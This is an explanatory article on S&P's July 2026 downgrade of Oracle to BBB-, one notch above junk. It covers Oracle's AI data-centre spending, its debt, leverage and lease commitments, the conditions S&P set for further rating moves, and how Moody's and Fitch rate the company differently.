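# Oracle's July 2026 downgrade to BBB-, one notch above junk

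## What happened to Oracle's credit rating, and the terms needed to follow it

On 9 July 2026 S&P Global Ratings lowered its long-term credit rating of Oracle, the American database and business-software company, from BBB to BBB-. BBB- is S&P's lowest investment-grade rating, and investors call anything below it junk. According to PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026), S&P also cut Oracle's short-term rating from A-2 to A-3. It gave both ratings a stable outlook, meaning it did not expect to change them again over the next year or two.

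Oracle was building data centres for AI companies, and the work was using far more cash than S&P had forecast. The downgrade to BBB- left the company, which had $129.5 billion of debt, one notch above junk. Lenders had been asking for a year whether Oracle's debt deserved an investment-grade rating, and the downgrade made that question more pressing.

Oracle's shares rose 2.7% on the day of the downgrade, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, published on 16 July, reports a drop of nearly 6% "on Thursday", but that came a week later. A downgrade need not lower the share price, because shareholders keep the gains if the AI bet pays off, while lenders get back only the loan and interest.

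### Ratings and the line between BBB- and BB+

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. S&P Global Ratings calls its ratings "independent opinions on creditworthiness" in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). The borrower normally pays for the rating, and investors can look it up for free. Critics have long objected that this gives agencies a commercial reason to rate their clients too generously, citing the mortgage securities that held top ratings until they failed in 2007 and 2008. The agencies reply that investors would soon ignore an agency whose ratings were too lenient.

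Three agencies dominate the business: S&P, Moody's and Fitch. S&P and Fitch write their grades the same way, from AAA at the top through AA, A and BBB to BB, B and below, with a plus or a minus for the finer steps. Moody's has its own letters (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B) and uses the numbers 1 to 3 instead of plus and minus. Each step is a notch. Around the junk boundary the scales line up like this:

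| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Tier | Who had Oracle there after 9 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB+ | Baa1 | Investment grade | |
| BBB | Baa2 | Investment grade | Moody's and Fitch |
| BBB- | Baa3 | Investment grade, lowest notch | S&P |
| BB+ | Ba1 | Junk, highest notch | |
| BB | Ba2 | Junk | |

S&P was the only one of the three agencies to give Oracle the lowest investment-grade rating, though Moody's had a negative outlook on its rating, a sign that it might also downgrade the company. The Moody's and Fitch positions come from Ranganathan's *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, a Reuters analysis of 4 August 2026.

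Investment grade has ten notches, and Oracle's competitors for AI customers are near the top. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) lists Microsoft at AAA, Alphabet at AA+ and Amazon at AA. S&P rates Amazon seven notches above Oracle.

The short-term rating covers commercial paper, which is unsecured borrowing that a company repays within months. This rating matters little to Oracle so far. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed with US regulators on 22 June, lists a $10 billion commercial-paper programme, of which only $1.5 billion was outstanding at the end of May. Nearly all the rest of its debt is long-term, with the last bonds due in 2066.

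### How a database company came to rent out computing power

Oracle became known for its database software, which large organisations use to keep their records. Customers bought a licence and then paid every year for support. That support income is steady and requires little equipment. It still brought in $19.8 billion in fiscal 2026 (1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026), but that was only 1% more than the year before.

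Oracle's growth has come from the cloud, meaning software and computers that Oracle runs itself and rents to customers. Cloud services rose from 37% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2024 to 51% in fiscal 2026. Over the same two years, applications, such as accounting and personnel programs, fell from 65% of cloud revenue to 47%. Infrastructure, meaning rented computing power, now brings in the larger share.

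AI developers are the customers behind that change. They need very large numbers of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and buildings with enough electricity to power them. In July 2025 Oracle and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of additional capacity under Stargate, a $500 billion programme of AI data centres in the United States. By October 2025 Oracle also had multi-year computing contracts with xAI and Meta, according to Investing.com's *Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025). Cloud infrastructure supplied 27% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expects it to supply almost 60% by fiscal 2028.

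Oracle has to spend money on AI computing before it earns revenue from it, whereas a customer who buys a database licence is paying for a copy of software that already exists. After signing an AI computing contract, Oracle rents a data centre and fills it with chips and servers. Only then does it start to earn revenue, which is spread over the years of the contract. Some customers now pay for the chips in advance or bring their own, but Oracle still has to find most of the money first.

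Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon faced the same bills but could at first pay them out of their own earnings. The Next Web put Google's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, at about $73 billion for the previous year. Oracle's operations brought in $32.0 billion in fiscal 2026 before capital expenditure. Oracle also started with less room to borrow. At the end of May 2025, before most of its AI spending, it already owed $92.6 billion and had only $21.0 billion of stockholders' equity. Its assets included $62.2 billion of goodwill, which is the amount it had paid for other companies above the value of their identifiable net assets.

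The contrast has since narrowed a little. Quirke noted in July 2026 that none of the big spenders could still fund the build-out entirely from the cash they generate, and that all of them had been selling bonds. PPC Land mentions an $85 billion share sale by Alphabet. But unlike Oracle, a company that starts with almost no net debt can borrow a lot before a rating agency worries.

### The fiscal 2026 accounts

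Oracle (2026) published its results for the year on 10 June. Revenue grew 17%, cloud infrastructure revenue grew 77%, and the company spent $1.74 on long-lived assets for every dollar its operations brought in.

| Billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 67.4 |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue (included above) | 10.2 | 18.1 |
| Cash from operations | 20.8 | 32.0 |
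| Capital expenditure | 21.2 | 55.7 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 |
| Interest expense | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Reported debt at year-end | 92.6 | 129.5 |
| Cash at year-end | 10.8 | 31.3 |
| Remaining performance obligations at year-end | 138 | 638 |

Most of the argument about Oracle's rating turns on four terms.

**Free cash flow** is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets (for Oracle, mostly chips, servers and other data-centre equipment). Oracle's free cash flow in fiscal 2026 was -$23.7 billion ($32.0 billion minus $55.7 billion). A company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or run down its savings to keep spending at the same rate. As recently as the four quarters to August 2024, Oracle's free cash flow was positive, at $11.3 billion.

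Free cash flow can be calculated in different ways. Oracle's cash from operations included $4.6 billion that customers had paid in advance towards equipment, and without those payments the deficit would have been $28.3 billion. Moody's also appears to subtract dividends. It put Oracle's free cash flow for fiscal 2025 at minus $5.1 billion, while Oracle reported minus $0.4 billion, and the difference matches the $4.7 billion in dividends that Oracle paid that year. On the same basis, free cash flow for fiscal 2026 comes to about minus $29.5 billion. S&P uses its own version, called free operating cash flow.

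**Leverage** is debt divided by EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). EBITDA roughly measures what a business earns in a year before it pays its lenders, so leverage is roughly how many years of those earnings it would take to repay the debt. Oracle reported operating income of $20.6 billion, depreciation of $7.6 billion and amortisation of $1.7 billion, which add up to an EBITDA of $29.9 billion. Its debt of $129.5 billion is 4.3 times that. Ranganathan arrived at the same ratio and noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all below 1.

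The rating agencies adjust both debt and EBITDA, each in its own way. For 31 May 2025, S&P calculated a ratio of 3.3, while Moody's calculated one above 4. For May 2026, S&P's estimate was 3.6, well below the 4.3 given by the reported numbers. A leverage figure for Oracle therefore means little unless the reader knows who calculated it. EBITDA also leaves out depreciation. This matters more for a data-centre company than for a software company, because chips wear out or go out of date and have to be replaced. Oracle's depreciation nearly doubled in fiscal 2026.

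**Remaining performance obligations**, or RPO, are revenue that customers have signed for but Oracle has not yet recognised in its accounts. The total reached $638 billion at the end of May 2026, about nine and a half times the year's revenue, up from $138 billion a year earlier (Oracle, 2025). RPO is not cash or profit, because Oracle must first spend money to provide the service and the customer must then be able to pay. Roughly half of the total comes from OpenAI and so depends on that company's ability to pay.

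**Lease commitments** are signed agreements to rent data centres that are not yet ready. Oracle had roughly $260 billion of them, about twice its reported debt of $129.5 billion. The reported debt includes none of these commitments because, under accounting rules, a lease enters the balance sheet only when it begins. S&P expects the leases to begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029. S&P and other analysts use their own methods to count such commitments.

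On these numbers, Oracle seemed able to make its near-term debt payments. Its EBITDA covered the year's interest about six and a half times, and it held $31.3 billion in cash against $7.2 billion of debt due within twelve months. The doubts are about the next few years, when Oracle will spend much more and use up its cash quickly.

### From the first warning to the cut

S&P gave its first formal warning in July 2025, when it kept Oracle at BBB but changed the outlook from stable to negative. It expected capital expenditure of nearly $27 billion in fiscal 2026 and said it might cut the rating if Oracle's leverage stayed above 3.5 with no clear path back. S&P then put Oracle's leverage at 3.3. On 28 July 2025, Moody's also changed its outlook to negative while affirming its Baa2 rating, as Investing.com reported in *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025).

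The contracts then grew faster than anyone had forecast. In September Oracle announced that its RPO had reached $455 billion, up $317 billion in a single quarter, and raised its planned capital expenditure for the fiscal year from $25 billion to $35 billion. According to Investing.com's *Oracle's credit ratings affirmed amid AI infrastructure expansion* (2025), S&P raised its own forecast of the year's spending to $38 billion. It also raised the downgrade threshold from 3.5 to 4, reasoning that Oracle had to spend before the new revenue could arrive.

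That second change gave Oracle more time. S&P estimated that Oracle's leverage was 3.6 in May 2026, slightly above the original threshold and well below the new one. S&P may have been showing patience with a company in the middle of a costly transition, or it may have moved the threshold when its client came near it. S&P did say that it viewed borrowing for AI capacity more favourably than borrowing for share buybacks or acquisitions. That reason has some substance, because data centres, unlike buybacks, can produce the revenue to repay the loan.

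In February 2026 Oracle announced that it would raise up to $50 billion from lenders and shareholders. Oracle (2026) reported the following month that it had raised $30 billion within days. Bonds brought in $25 billion, and $5 billion came from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and later turns into ordinary shares. Oracle planned to raise up to $20 billion more through an "at-the-market" programme, in which a company gradually sells new shares on the exchange at the going price, but it had not sold any by 31 May. Oracle said that it did not expect to issue bonds beyond the announced amount in calendar 2026.

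The June results brought the largest surprise. Oracle's capital expenditure for fiscal 2026 was $55.7 billion, twice what S&P had expected the previous July. For fiscal 2027 Oracle planned to spend $90 billion to $95 billion, while S&P had forecast $60 billion. Oracle expected customers' advance payments and other timing effects to reduce its own net outlay to about $70 billion. To help pay for this, it planned to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity over the fiscal year, including the $20 billion share programme from February.

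In its annual report of 22 June, Oracle warned investors that a downgrade could increase its interest costs and affect the terms on which it rents data centres. S&P lowered the rating on 9 July and acknowledged that it had underestimated the scale of Oracle's investment. By then it expected leverage of about 4.5 in fiscal 2027, above even the loosened threshold.

### The "$250 billion" of data-centre spending

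Some coverage of the downgrade gave a much larger figure for Oracle's plans. The Next Web wrote on 16 July of "a $250 billion data-centre expansion plan" without giving a source. Oracle's June results contain no such plan, and neither does PPC Land's detailed account of S&P's report. The figure's origin is unclear, but there are three possible sources.

The most likely source of the $250 billion figure is Oracle's lease commitments. They total roughly $260 billion and concern data centres, and S&P drew attention to them in the downgrade. A writer could easily have rounded the total, or used one from an earlier date, and called it a plan.

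Morningstar, an investment-research firm, assumed in *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* that Oracle would need more than $250 billion of funding from debt, equity and leases combined between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2031. This is an outside estimate, and Oracle never announced it as a budget.

Oracle spent $55.7 billion on capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 and plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027. Morningstar expects more than $100 billion by fiscal 2028. These actual and projected figures also add up to about $250 billion over the three years, though nothing indicates that The Next Web added them.

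The confusion matters because capital expenditure and lease commitments are separate costs, and Oracle will owe both. The $90 billion to $95 billion is cash that Oracle expects to spend in one year, mostly on equipment. The $260 billion is rent for the buildings that house the equipment, on leases that run for 15 to 19 years, according to Andrew Chang, the S&P analyst whom Ranganathan interviewed. Spread evenly, the rent comes to about $14 billion to $17 billion a year once all the leases have begun.

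## Why S&P cut the rating and why it stopped at BBB-

S&P downgraded Oracle because the company was about to use far more cash than S&P had expected, and was spending it on a riskier business than the software that had earned it a BBB rating. S&P kept Oracle in investment grade because it expected the AI contracts to produce cash in their later years and believed that Oracle would sell shares if necessary to keep the rating.

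### The cash forecast

Oracle planned to spend at least 50% more in fiscal 2027 than the $60 billion S&P had expected. According to PPC Land, S&P attributed most of the increase to rising component costs and new contracts. The difference matters to lenders because new contracts bring in revenue, while higher component costs make the same revenue more expensive to earn unless Oracle can pass them on to customers.

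Because of the higher spending, S&P raised its forecast for Oracle's fiscal 2027 free operating cash flow deficit from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion. S&P had previously expected a deficit similar to fiscal 2026's.

S&P's forecast deficit of $42 billion depends on customers paying early, because it uses Oracle's estimate of a $70 billion net outlay. Without the prepayments and other timing effects behind that estimate, the deficit would be $62 billion to $67 billion. The forecast implies that the rest of Oracle's operations will bring in about $28 billion ($70 billion minus $42 billion), compared with $27.4 billion in fiscal 2026, excluding customer prepayments. S&P's definitions may differ slightly from Oracle's, but on these numbers S&P was not counting on the new data centres to add much cash in their first year.

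S&P admitted in its report that "we underestimated the scale of the investments required to expand the AI business". Its earlier forecasts bear this out:

| Billions of dollars | S&P forecast, July 2025 | S&P forecast, September 2025 | Last S&P forecast before the cut | Result or July 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, fiscal 2026 | nearly 27 | 38 | | 55.7 |
| Free operating cash flow, fiscal 2026 | about 1 | −10 | | −23.7 (Oracle's measure) |
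| Capital expenditure, fiscal 2027 | | | 60 | 90 to 95 (Oracle's plan) |
| Free operating cash flow, fiscal 2027 | | | −24 | nearly −42 (S&P's new forecast) |

S&P's September 2025 forecast is the hardest to excuse because fiscal 2026 was already almost four months old. It was $17.7 billion too low on capital expenditure, even though S&P had been more pessimistic than Oracle. *Oracle's credit ratings affirmed amid AI infrastructure expansion* also records that S&P then expected annual spending to peak above $60 billion in fiscal 2028. Oracle now planned to spend far more than that a year earlier.

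These errors all ran in the same direction, which is a reason to treat the new $42 billion figure as uncertain too, and as more likely too small than too large.

### Leverage was already over the limit

S&P had said it might downgrade Oracle if adjusted leverage went above 4x. In July 2026 it forecast leverage in the "mid-4x" area for fiscal 2027. According to a report in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026), S&P expected the ratio to stay above 4x for two years. S&P appears to have cut the rating because Oracle exceeded this limit.

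S&P's previous leverage forecast had been worse, at 4.8. In September 2025, when it raised the limit to 4, S&P already thought leverage might exceed 4 in both fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028. So for months it forecast a breach of its own limit while keeping Oracle at BBB with a negative outlook, and the forecast had improved by the time S&P cut the rating.

The improvement came partly from equity. S&P counted in Oracle's favor February's $5 billion of convertible preferred stock, which never has to be repaid, and the $20 billion of common stock that Oracle planned to sell. Both reduce the amount Oracle has to borrow.

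Leverage alone therefore does not explain the timing. A negative outlook gives a company a chance to change course, but S&P learned in June that Oracle would spend faster instead. S&P said in its report that the underestimate had affected its "overall view of Oracle's creditworthiness", which covered more than one ratio and included the kind of company Oracle was becoming.

### A riskier kind of business

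A rating agency will tolerate more debt at a given rating if a company's income is dependable. Oracle's BBB rating rested on software customers who find it hard to leave, but S&P expected cloud infrastructure to grow from 27% of revenue to almost 60% within two years. If S&P is right, that shift would justify a lower rating even with the same leverage.

S&P said the fast growth of AI infrastructure had made Oracle a riskier borrower overall, Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reported. It cited the growing need for capital expenditure, an uncertain path to profit, fast-changing competition, and dependence on a few customers. It called one of those customers, OpenAI, a "key credit risk".

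S&P's concern about competition is mostly about what would happen in a downturn. SpaceX had begun leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, and S&P thought Meta might start leasing out its own. More sellers would lower the rents Oracle could charge when its contracts come up for renewal. PPC Land notes that SpaceX's deal with Anthropic was a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. A lease that short suggests the market has not settled on normal terms, which makes renewal prices years from now very hard to forecast.

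S&P also expected Oracle to suffer more than Amazon, Google or Microsoft if demand fell. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* explains that the larger companies can use spare computers for their own services, such as search engines, shops and office software. Oracle rents most of its capacity to outsiders, so an empty data centre is more likely to stay empty. The larger companies also have deeper reserves and could keep spending through a slump that forced Oracle to stop.

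S&P described current demand for AI computing as robust, but it was worried about later years, after Oracle has committed itself to the data centres. It counted the move towards customer prepayments in Oracle's favour, because they leave Oracle with less of its own money at risk before revenue arrives.

### Why S&P stopped at BBB-

Four days after the cut, S&P Global Ratings held a public call named "Oracle Downgrade Explained". S&P listed Andrew Chang as the speaker and a colleague as moderator, so the remarks on Oracle were probably his. Kevin Koharki, who teaches accounting at Purdue University, quotes the call most fully in a *Fortune* commentary that criticizes the rating, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026).

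S&P said that Oracle's credit metrics were not currently investment-grade, and that Oracle and SpaceX were "both no doubt outliers for investment-grade". It called Oracle a "show me" story with limited visibility, and described AI infrastructure as a "no moat business", meaning that a company has little to stop competitors from taking its customers. It also said that it was routinely "playing catch up" with Oracle's capital expenditure.

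S&P said it kept the rating in investment grade because of the cash it expected Oracle to collect in years three, four and five of its contracts. "We are still giving the company time to prove their business case," it said. By S&P's own account, the BBB- rating therefore depends on its forecast for fiscal 2029 and after.

The forecast is reasonable in principle, because a company whose contracts are all profitable can still run growing deficits while it expands, and those deficits end when growth slows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each contract costs $100 at the start and then brings in $35 a year for five years, after rent and power. It earns back its cost during the third year and ends $75 ahead. If the company signs one contract in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, its cash flow is −$65, then −$95, then −$155. If it signs none in the fourth year, its cash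 flow rises to $245.

Bad contracts, however, look much like good ones in the early years. At $18 a year, each contract would lose $10 over its life, yet the company's deficits would widen in the same way for the first three years. An outsider could tell the two apart only by knowing what a single contract costs and earns. S&P conceded that these "unit economics" remain opaque at Oracle. They will become clear over time, which is why S&P spoke of a "show me" story, but Oracle will have borrowed most of the money by then.

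In his interview with Ranganathan, Chang called the mismatch in length between Oracle's customer contracts and its data-centre leases an "absolutely key risk". Oracle's AI customers sign for up to five years, while the leases run for much longer. So the profitable period in S&P's forecast is the last three years of a first contract, after which Oracle has to find a customer again.

### Oracle's promise to protect the rating

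S&P also stopped at BBB- because it believed Oracle was firmly committed to an investment-grade rating. Oracle has repeatedly stated that commitment on its earnings calls. S&P cited the $5 billion of preferred stock and the planned $20 billion share sale as evidence that Oracle's financial policy was more conservative than a year earlier. It expected Oracle to raise more capital over the next two to three years, and to sell further shares after 2026 if its credit metrics weakened enough to threaten the rating.

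A promise backed by share sales is more credible than a promise alone, because selling shares dilutes existing shareholders, including the people who control the company. S&P counted Oracle's planned $20 billion of share sales both as a sign of good intentions and as a reason to forecast lower leverage, but Oracle had not sold any of those shares by the end of May.

Selling shares also becomes more expensive when Oracle would most need to do it. Ranganathan reported on 4 August that the share price had halved since June, to $129. At that price Oracle would have to issue about 155 million shares to raise $20 billion, twice as many as in June. Oracle could still raise the money, and it would protect lenders just as well, but the sale would dilute existing shareholders about twice as much.

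The promise also does not bind Oracle. When Oracle announced its funding plan in February, it listed its "anticipated credit ratings" among the forward-looking statements that might turn out differently. This is standard legal wording for American companies, but it means that lenders who rely on the commitment are relying on management's intentions, which S&P could judge only by what Oracle had done so far.

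### What would move the rating again

S&P said it could cut Oracle to junk if any one of three conditions were met. An upgrade back to BBB would require Oracle to meet all of several conditions, which S&P thought unlikely within two years.

| Direction | S&P's condition | Where Oracle stood in July 2026, on S&P's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to junk | S&P expects Oracle to sustain adjusted leverage above 4.5 | 3.6 in May, with a forecast peak of 4.4 |
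| Cut to junk | S&P comes to believe that Oracle is not on a path to positive free operating cash flow by fiscal 2029 | Deficit to peak in fiscal 2027, with positive cash flow by fiscal 2029 |
| Cut to junk | S&P takes a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry as a whole | Demand strong, profitability uncertain |
| Upgrade to BBB | Oracle meets its growth objectives, consistently generates positive free operating cash flow, and brings leverage towards the mid-3x area on a sustained basis | Cash flow negative, leverage rising |

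The third condition has no numerical threshold. S&P could apply it after a failure at OpenAI or a general loss of confidence in AI spending, even if Oracle's accounts still matched S&P's forecast. Oracle's management can do little about such an event except reduce the company's debt beforehand.

The leverage needed for an upgrade, around 3.5, is close to the 3.6 that S&P calculated for May 2026. To regain BBB, Oracle would have to finish the expansion and bring leverage back to roughly its level at the time of the downgrade, with the new data centres earning enough to cover their costs.

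### Positive cash flow by fiscal 2028 or 2029?

Accounts of S&P's decision differ by a year on the deadline in the second condition. PPC Land gives fiscal 2029. Koharki writes that the rating could come under pressure if Oracle fails to produce positive free cash flow in 2028, and that S&P forecasts negative cash flow from 2025 to 2027 and positive cash flow in 2028.

Fiscal 2029 is almost certainly the right year for S&P's cash-flow condition. PPC Land gives that year both for the condition and for when S&P expects Oracle to meet it. BondbloX reports that S&P expects the deficit to narrow to about $25 billion in fiscal 2028, so S&P is very unlikely to threaten a cut if cash flow isn't positive that year. S&P's announcement also described a "stretched leverage and cash-flow profile over the next two years", which from July 2026 means fiscal 2027 and 2028.

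Koharki also states the leverage condition loosely. He writes that Oracle must maintain or lower its current ratio of debt to EBITDA, but S&P expected the ratio to rise from 3.6 to 4.4 with no change in the rating.

Koharki's dates may differ because some financial databases label a fiscal year ending in May with the previous calendar year. If he used one, his years of negative cash flow, 2025 to 2027, would be Oracle's fiscal 2026 to 2028, and his positive 2028 would be fiscal 2029, as PPC Land reports. That would also explain why he lists 2025 as negative when S&P had described Oracle's fiscal 2025 cash flow as slightly positive. But Koharki, like Oracle, calls the year of the $95 billion plan 2027, so the explanation does not fit his whole article.

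Under S&P's forecast, Oracle will spend about $67 billion more cash than it generates over fiscal 2027 and 2028, before paying any dividends. Oracle's plan to raise about $40 billion covers only fiscal 2027. In assigning a stable outlook, S&P therefore assumes that lenders and shareholders will keep supplying money until at least mid-2028.

### How close 4.4 is to 4.5

Three S&P leverage figures for Oracle circulated after the downgrade: 3.6, 4.4 and "mid-4x". Chang estimated leverage at 3.6 for May 2026, the end of the last fiscal year, and expected it to peak at 4.4 over the following two fiscal years. The written report's "mid-4x" is less precise but consistent with Chang's base case, in which leverage would stay just below the 4.5 limit.

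Chang's forecast peak of 4.4 for the ratio of debt to EBITDA is only slightly below 4.5. If debt matches the forecast, the ratio reaches 4.5 when EBITDA falls 2.2% short. If EBITDA matches the forecast, debt has to be 2.3% higher than expected. Chang presumably rounded his figure to one decimal place. A peak of 4.35 would leave room for a 3.3% shortfall in EBITDA, and a peak of 4.45 for only 1.1%.

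Oracle was not yet in this position in July. Its leverage was 3.6, so EBITDA could have fallen by 20% before leverage reached 4.5. That room disappears because Oracle plans to borrow and lease so much before the matching revenue arrives. A data centre that opens late would further reduce whatever room is left, because Oracle would already owe the money for the equipment while the EBITDA that S&P had forecast for that year would move into the next.

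Oracle could probably not stay within S&P's limit without the planned share sale. If EBITDA rose by half from fiscal 2026, to about $45 billion, and Oracle borrowed the $20 billion instead of selling shares, the extra debt would raise the peak ratio of debt to EBITDA from 4.4 to above 4.8. The $45 billion is an illustration, not S&P's forecast, but the increase is large enough that the conclusion would hold under a fairly different assumption.

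The 2.3% margin is small compared with S&P's past forecasting errors. It equals about $3 billion on the reported debt of $129.5 billion, and will be larger in dollars by the time leverage peaks because debt will have grown. But Oracle's own spending guidance for fiscal 2027 spans $5 billion, and S&P's forecast of fiscal 2026 capital expenditure was off by more than three times that amount.

Leverage above 4.5 times would not automatically make Oracle junk. Chang's own words were "We could downgrade Oracle if Oracle sustains leverage exceeding 4.5 times", which is more careful than Ranganathan's claim that 4.5 "will trigger another downgrade". If a late data centre pushed the ratio to 4.6 for two quarters, S&P could wait for the centre to open. Oracle could also sell more shares, as S&P expects it to.

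The word "sustains" can also work against Oracle, because S&P bases its judgement on forecasts and need not wait for the accounts. When it removed the BBB rating over a limit of 4, Oracle's latest leverage was 3.6. S&P could likewise cut Oracle to junk while reported leverage was still below 4.5, if it expected leverage to exceed that level for several years. However, S&P spent much of the previous year forecasting leverage above 4 without acting, and it had already raised the limit once. Its record suggests that it would first respond to a small miss with a negative outlook, which would give Oracle some months to raise equity.

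### Since the downgrade

S&P does not appear to have changed its rating, outlook or conditions between 28 October and early December 2026. Moody's and Fitch both affirmed their ratings on 2 November, when Oracle was preparing to sell $10 billion of notes. The Chinese financial site East Money reported that Moody's kept its Baa2 rating and negative outlook (*穆迪确认甲骨文"Baa2"高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望*, 2026) and that Fitch kept its BBB rating with a stable outlook (*惠誉确认甲骨文"BBB"发行人评级*, 2026).

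Oracle intended to combine the proceeds of the November notes with money from selling equity, which is the mix of debt and shares S&P had expected. But Oracle had said in February that it expected to issue no more bonds in calendar 2026, and it issued these notes within nine months. Its promise to defend its investment-grade rating is likewise a statement of what management intends to do if its spending plans hold.

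## Who rates Oracle higher and who would rate it lower

S&P, Moody's and Fitch agreed on Oracle's rating until July 2026. S&P had lowered it from BBB+ to BBB in June 2022 over the purchase of Cerner, a medical-records company (S&P Global Ratings, *Oracle Corp. Rating Lowered To 'BBB'*, 2022). Fitch made the same cut that November (Fitch Ratings, *Fitch Downgrades Oracle's IDR to 'BBB'; Outlook Negative; Rating Watch Resolved*, 2022). Neither Moody's nor Fitch has followed S&P down to the lowest investment-grade rating, but Moody's is less sure than Fitch about keeping its current rating.

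### Moody's: Baa2 with a negative outlook

Moody's shares most of S&P's worries. When it changed Oracle's outlook to negative in July 2025, it saw potential for "dramatic growth and solid profitability" in AI infrastructure, but expected debt and other liabilities to grow too, according to *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion*. In February 2026, it wrote that no other large cloud company had started building with so much leverage or such negative cash flow. It warned that Oracle's leverage "could approach 5x temporarily", Ranganathan reports.

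Moody's could expect a ratio of debt to EBITDA of 5 and still keep the rating at Baa2 because it expected the ratio to be that high only "temporarily". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has $130 billion of debt and $30 billion of EBITDA, a ratio of 4.3. It borrows $50 billion for data centres, but only a few open in the first year, so EBITDA reaches just $36 billion and the ratio rises to 5. The rest open in the second year, EBITDA reaches $50 billion, and the ratio falls to 3.6 without the company repaying any debt. An agency that expects the second year to go as planned can keep its rating unchanged despite the higher ratio in the first. Moody's negative outlook was a warning that Oracle's ratio might not fall as expected.

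Moody's forecast ratio of 5 could still be below S&P's limit of 4.5 for a cut to junk, because the two agencies measure the ratio differently. In May 2025 Moody's ratio for Oracle was above 4 when S&P's was 3.3, so Moody's was at least a fifth higher. If that gap still held, 5 on Moody's measure would be at most about 4.1 on S&P's. The conversion is rough, and Moody's made the forecast before Oracle announced its spending plan for fiscal 2027.

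By November, according to East Money, Moody's thought the whole AI build-out, including chips and leased buildings, could cost more than $500 billion. Moody's figure for free cash flow in the year to 31 August 2026 was minus $35 billion. If it subtracted dividends, as it seems to have done in 2025, the figure on Oracle's own definition would be nearer minus $29 billion. Adjusted leverage was still above 4. Moody's kept the outlook negative because of the size of the spending, uncertainty over how Oracle would finance it, and Oracle's reliance on OpenAI.

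Moody's also sees a drawback in Oracle's preference for renting its data centres. David Gonzales, a senior analyst there, told Ranganathan that leasing reduces the money Oracle needs at the start but limits its options later. A company short of cash can sell or borrow against a building it owns, but not one it rents.

### Fitch: BBB with a stable outlook

Fitch is the most confident of the three. It said in February 2026 that it would consider negative action if Oracle's debt stayed above 3.5 times its EBITDA, or above 4 times with rents included. Those stated limits are stricter than S&P's. Oracle's reported debt in May was 4.3 times its EBITDA, yet Fitch left the outlook stable.

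Fitch gave its reasons in *Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (October 2025). It considered the risk from AI manageable because Oracle was spending to fulfil multi-year contracts with financially strong customers, and it expected Oracle to recover the investment within the length of a typical contract. It also noted that Oracle's debts fall due gradually over decades, and estimated that free cash flow after dividends would exceed $10 billion a year once construction ended.

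Some of that reasoning is now out of date. Fitch expected capital expenditure to peak in fiscal 2027 at a little over $40 billion, less than half of what Oracle now plans for the year. It expected leverage to approach 3.5 in fiscal 2026 and fall meaningfully in fiscal 2028. The customers it called "financially strong" included OpenAI, which worries both S&P and Moody's.

But expected revenue has grown as well. In October 2025 Fitch forecast revenue approaching $100 billion by fiscal 2028. East Money reports that by November 2026 Fitch expected more than $180 billion in 2029, with free cash flow turning clearly positive in fiscal 2029 and capital expenditure falling sharply in that year and the next. Reaching that revenue from $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026 would require growth of about 39% a year for three years, compared with 17% last year. The forecast is plausible because Oracle had $664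 billion of contracted revenue by then, but it depends on the data centres opening on time and the customers paying.

Fitch also thought that Oracle had enough money for its near-term spending, with over $37 billion in cash and securities plus the $20 billion it was raising in November. About $10 billion of debt falls due in fiscal 2028, and Fitch expects Oracle to replace it with new borrowing, which will probably cost more. The notes due that year pay 2.30% to 4.50%, whereas the notes Oracle sold in November pay 7.000% to 8.650%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

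### How the same accounts lead to different ratings

The agencies disagree partly because they define debt and EBITDA differently, and those differences matter a great deal for Oracle. The table applies four simple methods to the fiscal 2026 figures in the annual report Oracle filed in June. None of these methods is an agency's actual formula.

| What counts as debt | What counts as EBITDA | Ratio |
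|---|---|---|
| Borrowings: $129.5 billion | Operating income plus depreciation and amortisation: $29.9 billion | 4.3 |
| Borrowings: $129.5 billion | The same, before stock pay and restructuring costs: $36.5 billion | 3.5 |
| Borrowings and leases already on the balance sheet: $167.4 billion | Operating income plus depreciation, amortisation and operating-lease costs: $32.7 billion | 5.1 |
| Borrowings and leases already on the balance sheet: $167.4 billion | The same, before stock pay and restructuring costs: $39.3 billion | 4.3 |

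An analyst might leave out stock pay because Oracle gives employees shares instead of cash, and restructuring costs because they should not recur every year. Fitch probably makes similar adjustments, since it forecast EBITDA margins in the middle to high 50s, and Oracle's fiscal 2026 margin was 54% with these adjustments and 44% without them. With the adjustments, Oracle was roughly at Fitch's limit of 3.5 in May, and the spending planned for fiscal 2027 will almost certainly push it above that limit.

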